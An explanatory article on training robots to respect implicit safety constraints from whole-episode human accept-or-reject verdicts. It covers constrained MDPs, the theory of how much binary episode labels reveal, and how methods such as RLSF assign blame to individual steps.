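# Learning safe robot behaviour from whole-episode human judgements

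## What a whole-episode safety judgement is

A whole-episode safety judgement is a person's single verdict, acceptable or unacceptable, on one complete run of a robot. The person watches the run or a recording of it, but does not mark when something went wrong, grade how bad it was or write down the standard they applied. Researchers train robots on these verdicts when nobody has managed to turn a safety requirement into a formula but people can still recognise a breach.

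The whole-episode safety judgement is an idea in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Most of the terms used to describe it come from that field.

### Reward, cost and threshold

Reinforcement learning divides a run into short time steps. At step $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$, which includes its position, speed and other sensor readings. It takes an action $a_t$, such as turning a wheel, which leads to a new state. The robot chooses each action by a rule called its policy, written $\pi$, which is now usually a neural network. One complete run is an episode, and the record of its states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$, is a trajectory. Each step also earns a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, a number that is higher the better the step served the task. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

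A designer could put safety into the reward as a deduction, but would then have to decide how many seconds of saved travel time a collision is worth. The usual alternative keeps the two apart. A cost $C(s_t, a_t) \geq 0$ is a penalty for what is unsafe about a step, and a threshold $b$ is the largest total penalty that still counts as acceptable. *ActSafe* (2024) gives a plain example from robot navigation: the reward is the negative distance to the destination, and the cost is 1 for each collision with an obstacle. The standard formulation of the problem, which goes back to Altman's work in the 1990s, is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

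$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t)\Big] \leq b$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the threshold. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, unless $\gamma = 1$, when all steps count equally.

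The constraint limits the average total cost per episode. With a threshold of 25 and no discounting, a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half just satisfies it. Limiting the total does not suit every hazard. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends a limit on the whole episode for things like energy consumption, and a limit on the expected cost at every step for avoiding accidents and damage.

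### From known costs to unknown ones

Most work on CMDPs takes the cost and the threshold as given. In November 2019, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* offered researchers a suite of simulated tasks for training under such constraints, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, meaning trial and error without serious harm. They were concerned with physical harm, since a robot that works among people should never injure them while it explores, and they expected training to move from simulators into the real world. In a simulator, the cost is easy to compute because the program already calculates every contact between the robot and an obstacle. *CRAX* (2026), a recent benchmark, still lists the cost function and its threshold as parts of the problem.

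Outside the simulator, somebody has to write the cost function. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, describe why this is hard for a self-driving car. The reward is easy to define as the time taken to reach the destination. The cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, account for every neighbouring vehicle and pedestrian, and settle questions people disagree on. Even once written, it might take too much computation to evaluate in a detailed simulator. Their method, RLSF, infers the cost from an evaluator's verdicts but still assumes that the threshold is known. In *TraCeS*, by Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), the learner starts with neither the cost nor the threshold.

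Low and colleagues motivate this with the example of a car that must briefly leave its lane to avoid a pothole. This is acceptable at low speed, but not at high speed on a clear road or in bad weather. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, so a designer might assign a cost of 1 to every step outside it and set a threshold.

A made-up example shows why this fails. Car A slows down, swings round the pothole and spends 30 steps off the lane. Car B drifts over the line for 30 steps at high speed on an empty road. Both incur a cost of 30, so any threshold accepts both or rejects both. If B's drift lasts only 10 steps, the count wrongly ranks B as safer than A, and any threshold low enough to reject B (below 10) also rejects A.

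The cost could be made less crude by raising it at high speed, lowering it near an obstacle and raising it again in rain. Some function of the car's situation and history would presumably give the right verdicts, but it is hard to write. Low and colleagues point to the size of the pothole, the behaviour of an animal on the road, the car's speed and the weather, and warn that an over-engineered specification could have unintended consequences of its own. They argue this only by illustration, since their experiments include no driving task of this kind and no carefully built driving cost for comparison. The example therefore explains the motive for the method but is not evidence that hand-written costs perform worse.

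A person who watched both recordings would probably pass A and fail B without using a formula. That person is applying an implicit constraint, which is an unwritten requirement that their verdicts reflect.

### The labelling rule

Low and colleagues represent the judge by an unknown function $\Psi$, the labelling rule. It takes a prefix $\tau_{0:t}$, the part of a trajectory up to step $t$, and returns 1 if no violation has occurred by step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Its value on a complete trajectory is the whole-episode judgement, and its value on a shorter prefix is a checkpoint label. The learner has access only to the values of $\Psi$ on labelled runs.

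Checkpoint labels narrow down when things went wrong. If the judge accepts the prefix up to step 20 and rejects the prefix up to step 40, the violation first occurred between steps 21 and 40, but the labels don't show at which step. In their main experiments, Low and colleagues supplied a label every 20 steps in episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps, and every 5 steps in shorter ones, so a 1,000-step episode had about 50 labels. "Trajectory-level" in that work therefore usually means several labels per run. Low and colleagues treat a single label at the end as a stricter special case and test it separately.

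Chirra and colleagues have the evaluator watch the whole trajectory and then label consecutive segments of a fixed length, rejecting any segment in which the robot enters an unsafe state. What happened in earlier segments doesn't affect a segment's label. If a robot hits something at step 30 and behaves well from then on, the segment from step 41 to step 60 is labelled safe, whereas every checkpoint label from step 40 onwards is a rejection. When the segment is as long as the episode, its label is a whole-episode judgement.

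They chose to label a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state because they expected people to apply that rule consistently. They thought that counting unsafe states, or leaving the decision to the evaluator's discretion, was more likely to produce contradictory labels. The rule doesn't fit the pothole example well, because there a human judge is useful for weighing the circumstances. It also makes it easier to replace the human judge with a program. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which concerns software agents that operate computers, an automatic detector checks for forbidden events after every action and marks the whole trajectory unsafe if it finds one. Most experiments on robots also use a program as the judge. It computes the labels from the simulator's true cost, called the oracle cost, and hides that cost from the learner.

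### Once violated, always violated

Low and colleagues make one structural assumption about the labelling rule, which they call monotone violation:

$$\text{if } \Psi(\tau_{0:t}) = 0, \text{ then } \Psi(\tau_{0:t'}) = 0 \text{ for every } t' \geq t$$

Later good behaviour cannot undo a violation. In a small study, for example, a human annotator rejected a run if HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, fell within 150 steps. If it falls at step 60, nothing it does in the remaining 90 steps changes the verdict.

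The assumption connects the labels to the CMDP. Without discounting, a running total of non-negative costs never decreases, so once it passes the threshold it stays past it, and the resulting labels are monotone. The converse also holds in a weak sense. Any monotone rule $\Psi$ can be reproduced exactly with a threshold of 0 and a cost at step $t$ of $\Psi(\tau_{0:t-1}) - \Psi(\tau_{0:t})$, where the empty prefix counts as accepted. This cost is 1 at the step where the verdict flips and 0 everywhere else, so its running total is $1 - \Psi(\tau_{0:t})$. However, it may depend on the whole episode so far, while the cost in a standard CMDP depends only on the current state and action.

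Some reasonable requirements, such as a limit on average speed over a run, break the assumption. A robot that starts too fast can slow down and finish within the limit. The pothole example can also break it. A judge who sees only the first second of the swerve, before the pothole comes into view, might reject it and then accept the complete run. Checkpoint labels therefore make sense only if the judge has enough context at each checkpoint, which is a reason to assign them after watching the whole run.

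### How it differs from other kinds of feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies the ways people can tell a learning robot what they want along nine dimensions. In this scheme, a whole-episode judgement evaluates the robot's behaviour instead of instructing it. The judgement covers one entire episode, without comparing it with others, and people usually give it when asked. The table compares this kind of feedback with five alternatives.

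| Signal | What the person does | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode judgement | Watches a run and accepts or rejects it | Whether a violation occurred somewhere in the run |
| Per-step labels | Marks every step as safe or unsafe | Which steps were unsafe |
| Comparison of two runs | Picks the better one | Which run ranks higher |
| Demonstration | Performs the task, or steers the robot through it | One acceptable way of doing it |
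| Live intervention | Supervises the run and takes over when necessary | When the person thought it necessary to step in |
| Task-success label | Checks the result | Whether the robot achieved the goal |

Per-step labels contain the most detail and take the most effort. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that feedback on trajectories takes fewer human interactions, because nobody has to label every pair of state and action. A 1,000-step episode needs one label instead of a thousand. Software can label the steps instead if the safety requirements are written down, but it can't check implicit constraints this way. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), for example, a monitor checks runs of robot arms against formal specifications and issues a verdict at each step.

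Comparisons are often easy to give, but they do not show where acceptable behaviour ends. If two runs both end in a crash, a judge can still prefer one of them. Researchers usually fit comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two runs' total scores. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so the model cannot identify the score at which a run becomes acceptable. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) calls a binary label on each episode a weaker form of feedback than a preference between trajectories. That seems fair for ranking behaviour but is less clear for a safety limit, because the binary label at least shows on which side of the limit a run fell. Preferences may also reflect more than safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*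 (2026) treats them as an unknown mixture of several objectives, so a person may favour a run because it was safer or merely because it was quicker. A safety verdict concerns only safety, provided that the judge sticks to the question.

To give demonstrations, a person has to be able to do the task. Demonstrating may be expensive or, as Chirra and colleagues note for robot arms, awkward when human and machine have different bodies. The learner also sees only good behaviour. If an expert driver never exceeds 40 km/h, the learner can't tell whether 40 was the limit or the driver was in no hurry. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) acknowledges that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations; the usual method looks for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely. Rejected runs supply some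 of the missing evidence because they cross the limit.

Unlike a verdict given after the run, a live intervention can prevent harm. However, it requires the supervisor's attention throughout, and afterwards one can only estimate how the run would have gone without it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes such interventions, which happen while the robot acts, from corrections, which come afterwards. Metz and colleagues observe that one can read a lack of feedback as silent agreement, though the supervisor may also have been looking elsewhere.

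Task-success labels are the easiest to confuse with safety judgements, since both consist of one yes or no at the end. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes, where designing a reward for each step is hard but checking whether the clothes are folded is easy. That check doesn't show whether the robot knocked over a lamp on the way. A success label may also go from 0 to 1 as the run continues, because an unfinished task can still succeed, whereas monotone violation rules out that change in a safety label. The two labels can coincide, as in the HalfCheetah study, where Low and colleagues switched off the reward and made staying upright the whole objective, so "did not fall" was the label for both safety and success.

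### Three meanings of "sparse"

Papers on this subject regularly describe their feedback as sparse, and the word covers three different shortages.

It can mean few labels per episode, at the extreme one verdict for a thousand steps. Low and colleagues mostly use the word this way. With so few labels, a rejection does not show which steps caused it. Checkpoint labels ease this problem but require more work from the judge.

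People may label only a few of the episodes. In one set of experiments, Low and colleagues capped the number of trajectories labelled during policy training at 1,000. Training on some of those tasks ran for 10 million steps in episodes of 500, or about 20,000 episodes, so the judge labelled at most about one in twenty, which makes it important to choose the right episodes to label.

"Sparse" can also mean that violations are rare within episodes. Chirra and colleagues use "sparse cost violations" in this sense, and suggest shorter segments for long episodes of this kind. If a long episode contains a single unsafe step, the judge's rejection also covers hundreds of safe ones. And if most episodes contain no violation, the judge may watch many before rejecting one.

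Labels on long segments are also uninformative when violations are frequent. In the driving simulator that Chirra and colleagues used, an untrained policy drove so badly that an evaluator would have had to reject every long segment, and a learner can't tell safe steps from unsafe ones if every label is a rejection. For those tasks, the team shortened the segments to a single step, which is per-step labelling again.

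## How much can be learned from one judgement per episode

One verdict on a thousand-step run does not show which step mattered, but a learner can gradually work out what each step contributes by comparing many runs that share some steps and differ in others. Similarly, a shopper who knew what they bought on each trip, but only the total they paid, could work out the price of each item after enough trips. In learning theory, the number of episodes needed depends heavily on whether the learner sees a number at the end of each run or only "accept" or "reject".

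### Recovering step rewards from a total

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied the more generous case, in which the learner sees a number. At the end of each episode it receives the sum of the step rewards, each blurred by random noise. It also knows which states it visited and which actions it took there, and there are finitely many of both. If episode $k$ took action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n_k(s,a)$ times, the number at its end is

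$$Y_k = \sum_{s,a} n_k(s,a)\, r(s,a) + \text{noise}$$

Every episode therefore adds one linear equation in the unknown rewards $r(s,a)$. Suppose a robot crosses a corridor twice and a doorway once for a total of 0.7, and on another run crosses the corridor once and the doorway twice for 0.8. If the totals are free of noise, a corridor crossing must be worth 0.2 and a doorway crossing 0.3. For noisy totals, Efroni and colleagues use least squares, choosing the rewards that minimise the squared differences between predicted and observed totals, plus a small penalty that keeps the solution stable.

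The equations can only separate steps whose frequencies vary independently. If every run crossed the corridor once and the doorway once, the learner could find that the two steps are worth 0.5 together, but not how much each is worth. The error guarantee has the same limit. It weights errors by how well the data cover each combination of steps, so estimates for rare combinations can be far off even when the predicted totals are good. These errors do little harm when the robot only has to collect reward, but safety often depends on states that a competent robot seldom enters.

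The learner also has to choose which runs to make. Theorists score its choices by regret, the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with using the best policy from the start. If the learner already knows the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues can keep regret to the order of $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|T\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $T$ is the number of steps per episode. At that rate, the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

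That algorithm has to solve a generally intractable optimisation problem before every episode. A version that uses Thompson sampling needs less computation. It adds random noise to the estimated rewards and then plans as if the noisy rewards were the true ones. Its regret still grows like $\sqrt{N}$, even with unknown dynamics, but is multiplied by a larger factor.

Later results narrowed the gap to ordinary step-by-step feedback. In *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025), Lancewicki and Mansour studied losses that change adversarially between episodes, where the learner sees only their sum over each episode. With known dynamics, their regret bound of order $T^2\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|N}$ matches the best known bound for policy optimization when the learner sees a separate loss for every step. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear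 MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024), by Cassel and colleagues, extends the theory beyond small tables of states, with bounds that do not depend on the number of states if rewards and dynamics are linear in known features.

### From a total to a verdict

A whole-episode judgement contains less than a total. Chatterji and colleagues modelled it as a random binary label whose probability depends on a score for the trajectory:

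$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \tau) = \sigma\big(w_\star^\top \phi(\tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of numbers that summarise the trajectory, such as how long a car spent outside its lane at high speed. The learner can compute these features but does not know the weights $w_\star$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability of acceptance. Under this model, verdicts on the same trajectory can vary, and they vary most when the weighted sum is near zero, whereas the labelling rule $\Psi$ always returns the same verdict.

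In this setting, regret measures lost acceptances:

$$\mathcal{R}(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(V_\star - V^{(i)}\big)$$

$V^{(i)}$ is the probability that the policy used in episode $i$ earns an acceptance, and $V_\star$ is the highest probability any policy can reach. Regret is therefore the expected number of avoidable rejections.

Before each episode, the algorithm fits the weights to past labels by logistic regression and estimates the dynamics from how often each transition occurred. It then adds a bonus to the predicted acceptance probability of trajectories whose features or transitions it has rarely seen, and runs the policy with the highest optimistic prediction. If the run goes badly, the data from it shrink the bonus. Chatterji and colleagues prove that regret then grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors, without assuming that individual steps have rewards.

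This shows that the labels contain enough information, but not that a computer can find the optimistic policy in reasonable time. The best action may depend on everything that has happened earlier in the episode. For example, one more risky manoeuvre could change the verdict on a borderline run, but would make almost no difference to a car whose score is already hopeless. Planning therefore has to cover all possible histories, which quickly becomes unmanageable.

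Chatterji and colleagues make two further assumptions to keep the computation efficient. One is that the features are sum-decomposable, meaning that a trajectory's features are the sum of contributions from each step, and each contribution depends only on that step's state and action. The pothole example from the previous section could meet this condition if the state included the car's speed, the weather and the distance to the pothole. The condition would fail if the judge also cared whether the driver had signalled before swerving, unless the state recorded the signal.

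The other assumption is explorability. Features from different steps must not overlap, and for every direction in feature space, some policy's expected features must have at least a minimum component in that direction. The algorithm can then use an exploration policy that covers all directions with probability $1/i^{1/3}$ in episode $i$. Its regret over $N$ episodes grows like $N^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$, so halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes instead of four.

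The explorability assumption is awkward for safety. If one feature counts collisions, the assumption requires that some policy collides regularly and that the exploration policy includes such behaviour. The algorithm would still choose the exploration policy with a probability of 1% in the millionth episode.

### Why labels that are almost always "accept" teach little

The bound of Chatterji and colleagues also contains a factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ measures how flat the logistic curve can get:

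$$\kappa = \max_{\tau,\, \lVert w \rVert \leq B} \frac{1}{\sigma'(w^\top \phi(\tau))}$$

The maximum is over all trajectories and all weight vectors of length at most $B$, with the features scaled to length at most 1. Chatterji and colleagues state that $\kappa$ is at most $\exp(B)$. This bound grows at the right rate but is slightly too low, because $1/\sigma'(x)$ equals $e^x + e^{-x} + 2$, which is 4 even at $x = 0$.

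The slope of the curve at a point with acceptance probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so where nearly every run passes, a real difference in score barely changes the labels. If a judge labels the same kind of run repeatedly, estimating its score with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 labels at $p = 0.5$, about 10,100 at $p = 0.99$ and about 100,000 at $p = 0.999$.

Regret understates this problem. Choosing a policy that passes 99% of the time over one that passes 99.9% adds only nine rejections per thousand episodes, but the chosen policy violates the requirement ten times as often.

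Information theory gives the same picture without assuming a logistic model. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a fraction $v$ of episodes contains a violation, one verdict carries on average at most

$$h(v) = -v\log_2 v - (1-v)\log_2(1-v)$$

bits. This comes to about 0.08 bits when 1% of episodes violate and about 0.011 bits at 0.1%. The learner needs at least 12 verdicts in the first case, and 88 in the second, to gain as much information as one fair coin toss provides.

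Most of that information comes from rejections. At a violation rate of 1%, a rejection carries 6.6 bits and an acceptance about 0.014. Low and colleagues capped some of their experiments at 1,000 labelled episodes. With one verdict per episode, that budget would yield about ten rejections at a violation rate of 1%. At 0.1%, it would yield one on average, with a 37% chance of none. The problem therefore gets worse as training succeeds, because a safer policy produces fewer rejections to learn from. A grade with several levels could carry more information than a verdict, if judges used the levels consistently.

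### Splitting an episode into labelled parts

One remedy is to ask for more labels per episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each episode into $m$ equal segments and studied how regret depends on $m$. Their bounds are not directly comparable with those of Chatterji and colleagues, because their learner tries to maximise the total reward underlying the labels, whereas Chatterji and colleagues' learner maximises the probability of acceptance.

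When the learner sees the summed reward of each segment, splitting an episode into $m$ segments hardly helps, because the best achievable regret does not depend on $m$, apart from logarithmic factors. More segments give more observations, but each covers a smaller part of the episode, and the two effects cancel when the goal is to estimate the episode's total.

Binary labels behave very differently. Each segment receives a label drawn from the logistic curve at its summed reward, and the regret bound contains the factor

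$$\exp\left(\frac{T\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest size a step reward can have. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with almost the same exponential factor, so no cleverer algorithm can remove it. Their proof uses an environment in which a good path earns $r_{\max}$ at every step and a bad path slightly less. Over a long segment both scores are so high that the judge accepts nearly everything, and the labels hardly distinguish the paths.

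In the paper's simulation, with nine states, five actions, 100 steps per episode and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, regret over 30,000 episodes fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. The exponential factor in the upper bound on regret is about 70 billion for one label per episode and about 3.5 for twenty. Regret could not exceed 3 million even if the learner chose the worst policy every time, so the upper bound is uninformative at one label per episode. The lower bound for one label applies only after more than $10^{20}$ episodes, so for practical run lengths the simulation is better evidence than either theorem.

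The benefit of shorter segments also depends on the model's assumption that a short segment scores close to zero, so its label varies from run to run almost like a coin toss. This assumption suits ratings of quality better than verdicts on safety, because a person who checks a one-second clip for collisions will accept almost every clip. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, and each violation falls at random in one of twenty segments, labelling all twenty raises the information per episode from about 0.08 bits to only about 0.12. Shorter segments help much more when long ones nearly always fail, as in the driving simulator of Chirra and colleagues.

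When violations are rare, labelling checkpoints only in rejected episodes takes fewer extra labels. Under monotone violation, an accepted episode has no unacceptable prefix, so its verdict already determines every checkpoint label. In a rejected episode of 1,000 steps, the first violation could be at any of the 1,000 steps, and about ten checkpoint labels are enough to find it, because each can halve the range and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

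Suppose the first violation occurs at step 637. The judge accepts the prefix up to step 500, rejects the one up to 750 and accepts the one up to 625, which leaves steps 626 to 750. Checks at 688, 657, 641, 633, 637, 635 and 636 narrow this down to step 637. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, a hundred episodes need about 110 labels, compared with 5,000 if the judge labels every twentieth step of every episode. The adaptive labels also locate the violation more precisely.

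The search needs an accurate judge who can replay the recording. One wrong answer discards the half that contains the violation, and a requirement that breaks the monotone assumption may have no first violation to find. Even if every answer is correct, the search finds only the moment when the verdict changes, and the mistake that made a collision unavoidable may have come earlier.

### Are outcome labels harder to learn from than step labels?

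Language model researchers face a similar choice between grading only the final answer and grading every reasoning step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, challenged the common view that grading only the outcome makes learning fundamentally harder. They considered offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot collect more. The learner fits step rewards to the recorded totals by least squares, as Efroni and colleagues did, then passes those rewards to an algorithm designed for step feedback.

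A fitted model could overrate the first half of a run and underrate the second. These errors would cancel in the predicted total but could mislead the learner about a new policy that combines the halves differently. A crude analysis would require the recorded data to contain every whole trajectory that the new policy might produce. Suppose the data come from random choices between two actions at each of 20 steps. A new policy that always makes one particular sequence of choices produces its trajectory about a million times ($2^{20}$) as often as it occurs in the data, but at each step it takes its chosen action only twice as often.

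Jia and colleagues prove that this much smaller ratio, written $C$ below, is what counts. In a Markov decision process, runs that reach the same state by different routes can continue in the same ways. If a state is common in the data, its various beginnings and endings occur in many combinations, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. For $N$ recorded trajectories with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted value of any policy $\pi$ is at most of the order

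$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Outcome feedback is thus no harder than step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the length of the episode.

Those polynomial factors can be large for a robot. Under this bound, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy can grow with $T^3$, or eightfold when episodes double in length. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example that shows why length matters. Each step has a better and a worse action, and the learner sees only a random label, either 0 or $T$, whose average equals the episode's total reward. If the better action earns 1 and the worse one 0, the choice at a single step changes the probability of the high label by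 $1/T$. A learner that simply compares episodes with different choices at that step needs about $T^2$ of them before the difference equals its standard error. That is 400 episodes of 20 steps, or a million episodes of 1,000 steps. If the learner saw the reward for each step, one episode would reveal the better action at every step.

A robot that learns by trial and error must also decide where to collect data. For this online case, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the number of episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows like $C_{\text{cov}} T^3/\varepsilon^2$, apart from a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$, called coverability, is small when a single distribution over states and actions can cover everything the candidate policies would visit. The bound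 holds in very large or infinite state spaces and is larger than a comparable bound for feedback at every step by only about a factor of $T$.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm fits the reward model and the estimate of long-term value together. They show that fitting the reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because a wrong model may keep the robot in a region where no run exposes the error. They also construct two-step problems with $d$ features in which step feedback needs a number of episodes that grows like $d^2$, but outcome feedback needs exponentially many, even when the dynamics are known. These problems don't contradict the favourable bound, which depends on coverability, because they are easy only by a measure based on the structure of the reward function.

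How far these results apply to safety verdicts depends on the judge's rule. Chen and colleagues allow a random binary label if its average is a sum of step rewards. A rule against entering a forbidden state can fit this form, as long as the state records whether the robot has already broken the rule, because the verdict then equals 1 minus the total cost. The verdict of a judge who weighs several minor faults against each other does not fit. Jia and colleagues assume that the learner sees the total itself. When they extend their analysis to comparisons between two runs, the bound gains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible totals, again because the logistic curve is flat at its ends.

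### From the theorems to a robot

The regret bounds for binary labels assume finitely many states and actions. Ten sensor readings, each rounded to ten levels, give ten billion states, and the bounds grow with that number. Chen and colleagues avoid this dependence, but they assume that the candidate functions include a close approximation to the truth, and their main algorithm must solve an optimisation problem that they describe as computationally inefficient. Neither approach lets us predict how many verdicts a neural network needs to learn continuous control of a robot arm.

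The logistic model allows for a judge who sometimes gives different verdicts on the same run, because it specifies only the probability of each verdict. But it assumes that this probability stays constant for a given run. A judge who becomes stricter over an afternoon, or a second judge with a different standard, would change the weights that the learner is trying to estimate.

These theorems also assume that the learner maximises a single quantity. For Chatterji and colleagues, that quantity is the chance of acceptance, so if the verdicts concerned only safety, a car that never left its parking space might be optimal. The constrained problem, in which the robot pursues a task reward while keeping enough of its runs acceptable, needs further analysis.

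A learner with low regret can still be unsafe. Regret that grows like $\sqrt{N}$ allows the number of avoidable rejections to rise without limit, and each of them could be a collision. Optimistic algorithms add to the risk by favouring behaviour they have little data on. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proves that, under technical assumptions, a learner can avoid every unsafe action during training. However, its method, SABRE, needs a judge to label individual pairs of state and action whose safety is still uncertain, rather than whole episodes.

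## Working out which steps caused a rejection

The methods tested on simulated robots use neural networks instead of tables of states and actions, and they lack the regret guarantees. A network outputs a number for each step of a run, and training adjusts the network until the numbers for the whole run fit the judge's verdict. Two of these methods, RLSF and TraCeS, combine the numbers by multiplying them.

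### A product of step factors

Give each step $t$ a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and let the predicted probability that the judge accepts the run be

$$P = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p_t$$

A factor of 1 leaves the probability as it was, and a factor of 0 makes rejection certain. No step can raise the probability, which suits a judge for whom later good behaviour never undoes a violation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step gets its own share of the total, $-\ln p_t$, called its surrogate cost. Here is a run of five steps:

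| Step | Factor | Probability so far | Surrogate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.693 |
| Fourth | 0.97 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0.475 | 0 |

The surrogate costs add up to 0.744, and the third step accounts for 93% of that.

The learner has to find these factors from verdicts, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln P$ for an accepted run and $-\ln(1-P)$ for a rejected one. For an accepted run, the loss equals the total surrogate cost, so training pushes every step's cost down with a strength of 1. For a rejected run, differentiating the loss shows that training pushes every step's cost up with a strength of $P/(1-P)$, or about 0.91 in the example.

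A single verdict therefore applies equally to all five steps. If the second and fourth steps also occur in many accepted runs, their costs fall. The third step's cost stays high because it occurs mostly in rejected runs.

The strength $P/(1-P)$ also limits how much one bad step lowers the scores of the other steps in its run. Once the network assigns a factor near 0 to a step that explains the rejection, $P$ is near 0 too, and the rejection hardly affects the other steps.

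### RLSF: each state takes its segment's label

Chirra and colleagues use a product because the judge is told to reject a segment if any state in it is unsafe, so a segment is safe only if all its states are. RLSF assumes that each state-action pair is safe or unsafe in itself, so the factor $p(s_t, a_t)$ does not depend on what happened earlier.

Fitting this product directly is unstable on long segments. If an untrained network gives every state a factor of 0.5, the product over 500 steps is about $3 \times 10^{-151}$. A rejection then has almost no effect, while an acceptance lowers all 500 costs at full strength. If the acceptances bring the product $P$ close to 1, the strength of the next rejection, $P/(1-P)$, becomes very large. Chirra and colleagues took a few training steps with this loss on whole-trajectory labels and found large gradients that quickly vanished or exploded.

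Their remedy is a surrogate loss. For rejected segments, it replaces the expression on the left with the one on the right:

$$1 - \prod_t p(s_t, a_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \prod_t \big(1 - p(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that at least one state is unsafe, and the right-hand side is the probability that all of them are. Most rejected segments contain some safe states, but the logarithm of the right-hand side splits into a separate term for each state. Each state takes the label of its segment. The algorithm pools the states, samples from them at random and trains an ordinary classifier to tell "safe" from "unsafe". Safe states in rejected segments are wrongly labelled unsafe, but no unsafe state is labelled safe, because any segment containing one is rejected.

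Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the exact one, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the exact loss. This bound can be very loose. For a rejected segment with one unsafe state and 499 safe ones, the correct factors (0 for the unsafe state and 1 for the rest) give an exact loss of 0 but an infinite surrogate loss. Training on the surrogate therefore can't arrive at the correct factors.

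It arrives at a ratio of frequencies:

$$p_*(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)}$$

Here $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the pair occurs in accepted and rejected segments. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to any pair that scores below one half, and 0 to the others. Suppose a harmless state occurs once in each of 30 accepted and 50 rejected segments. It scores 30/80 = 0.375, so RLSF treats it as unsafe.

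Minimising the exact loss would avoid this mistake if each of the 50 rejected segments also contained an unsafe state that never occurs in accepted segments. The factors for those unsafe states would fall to 0, so the rejections would stop affecting the harmless state's factor, and the 30 acceptances would push it up to 1. The labels contain enough information to identify the state as harmless, but the surrogate loss doesn't use that information.

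A harmless state's score is the share of its occurrences that fall in accepted segments. If every run starts from the same position and the judge rejects 60% of whole runs, the starting position scores 0.4 and incurs a cost, even though the robot can't avoid it. Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer with more data or shorter segments. In this example, though, more runs of the same policy would only estimate the same 0.4 more precisely. The score rises when the policy improves and the judge accepts more runs.

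RLSF misclassifies fewer harmless states when segments are shorter. If every step had an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a harmless state would share a 1,000-step segment with an unsafe one 63% of the time, and RLSF would misclassify it. This would happen 39% of the time with 500-step segments and 9% with 100-step segments. Real violations tend to cluster, so these numbers are only a rough guide. RLSF is guaranteed to avoid the error only when each segment is a single step.

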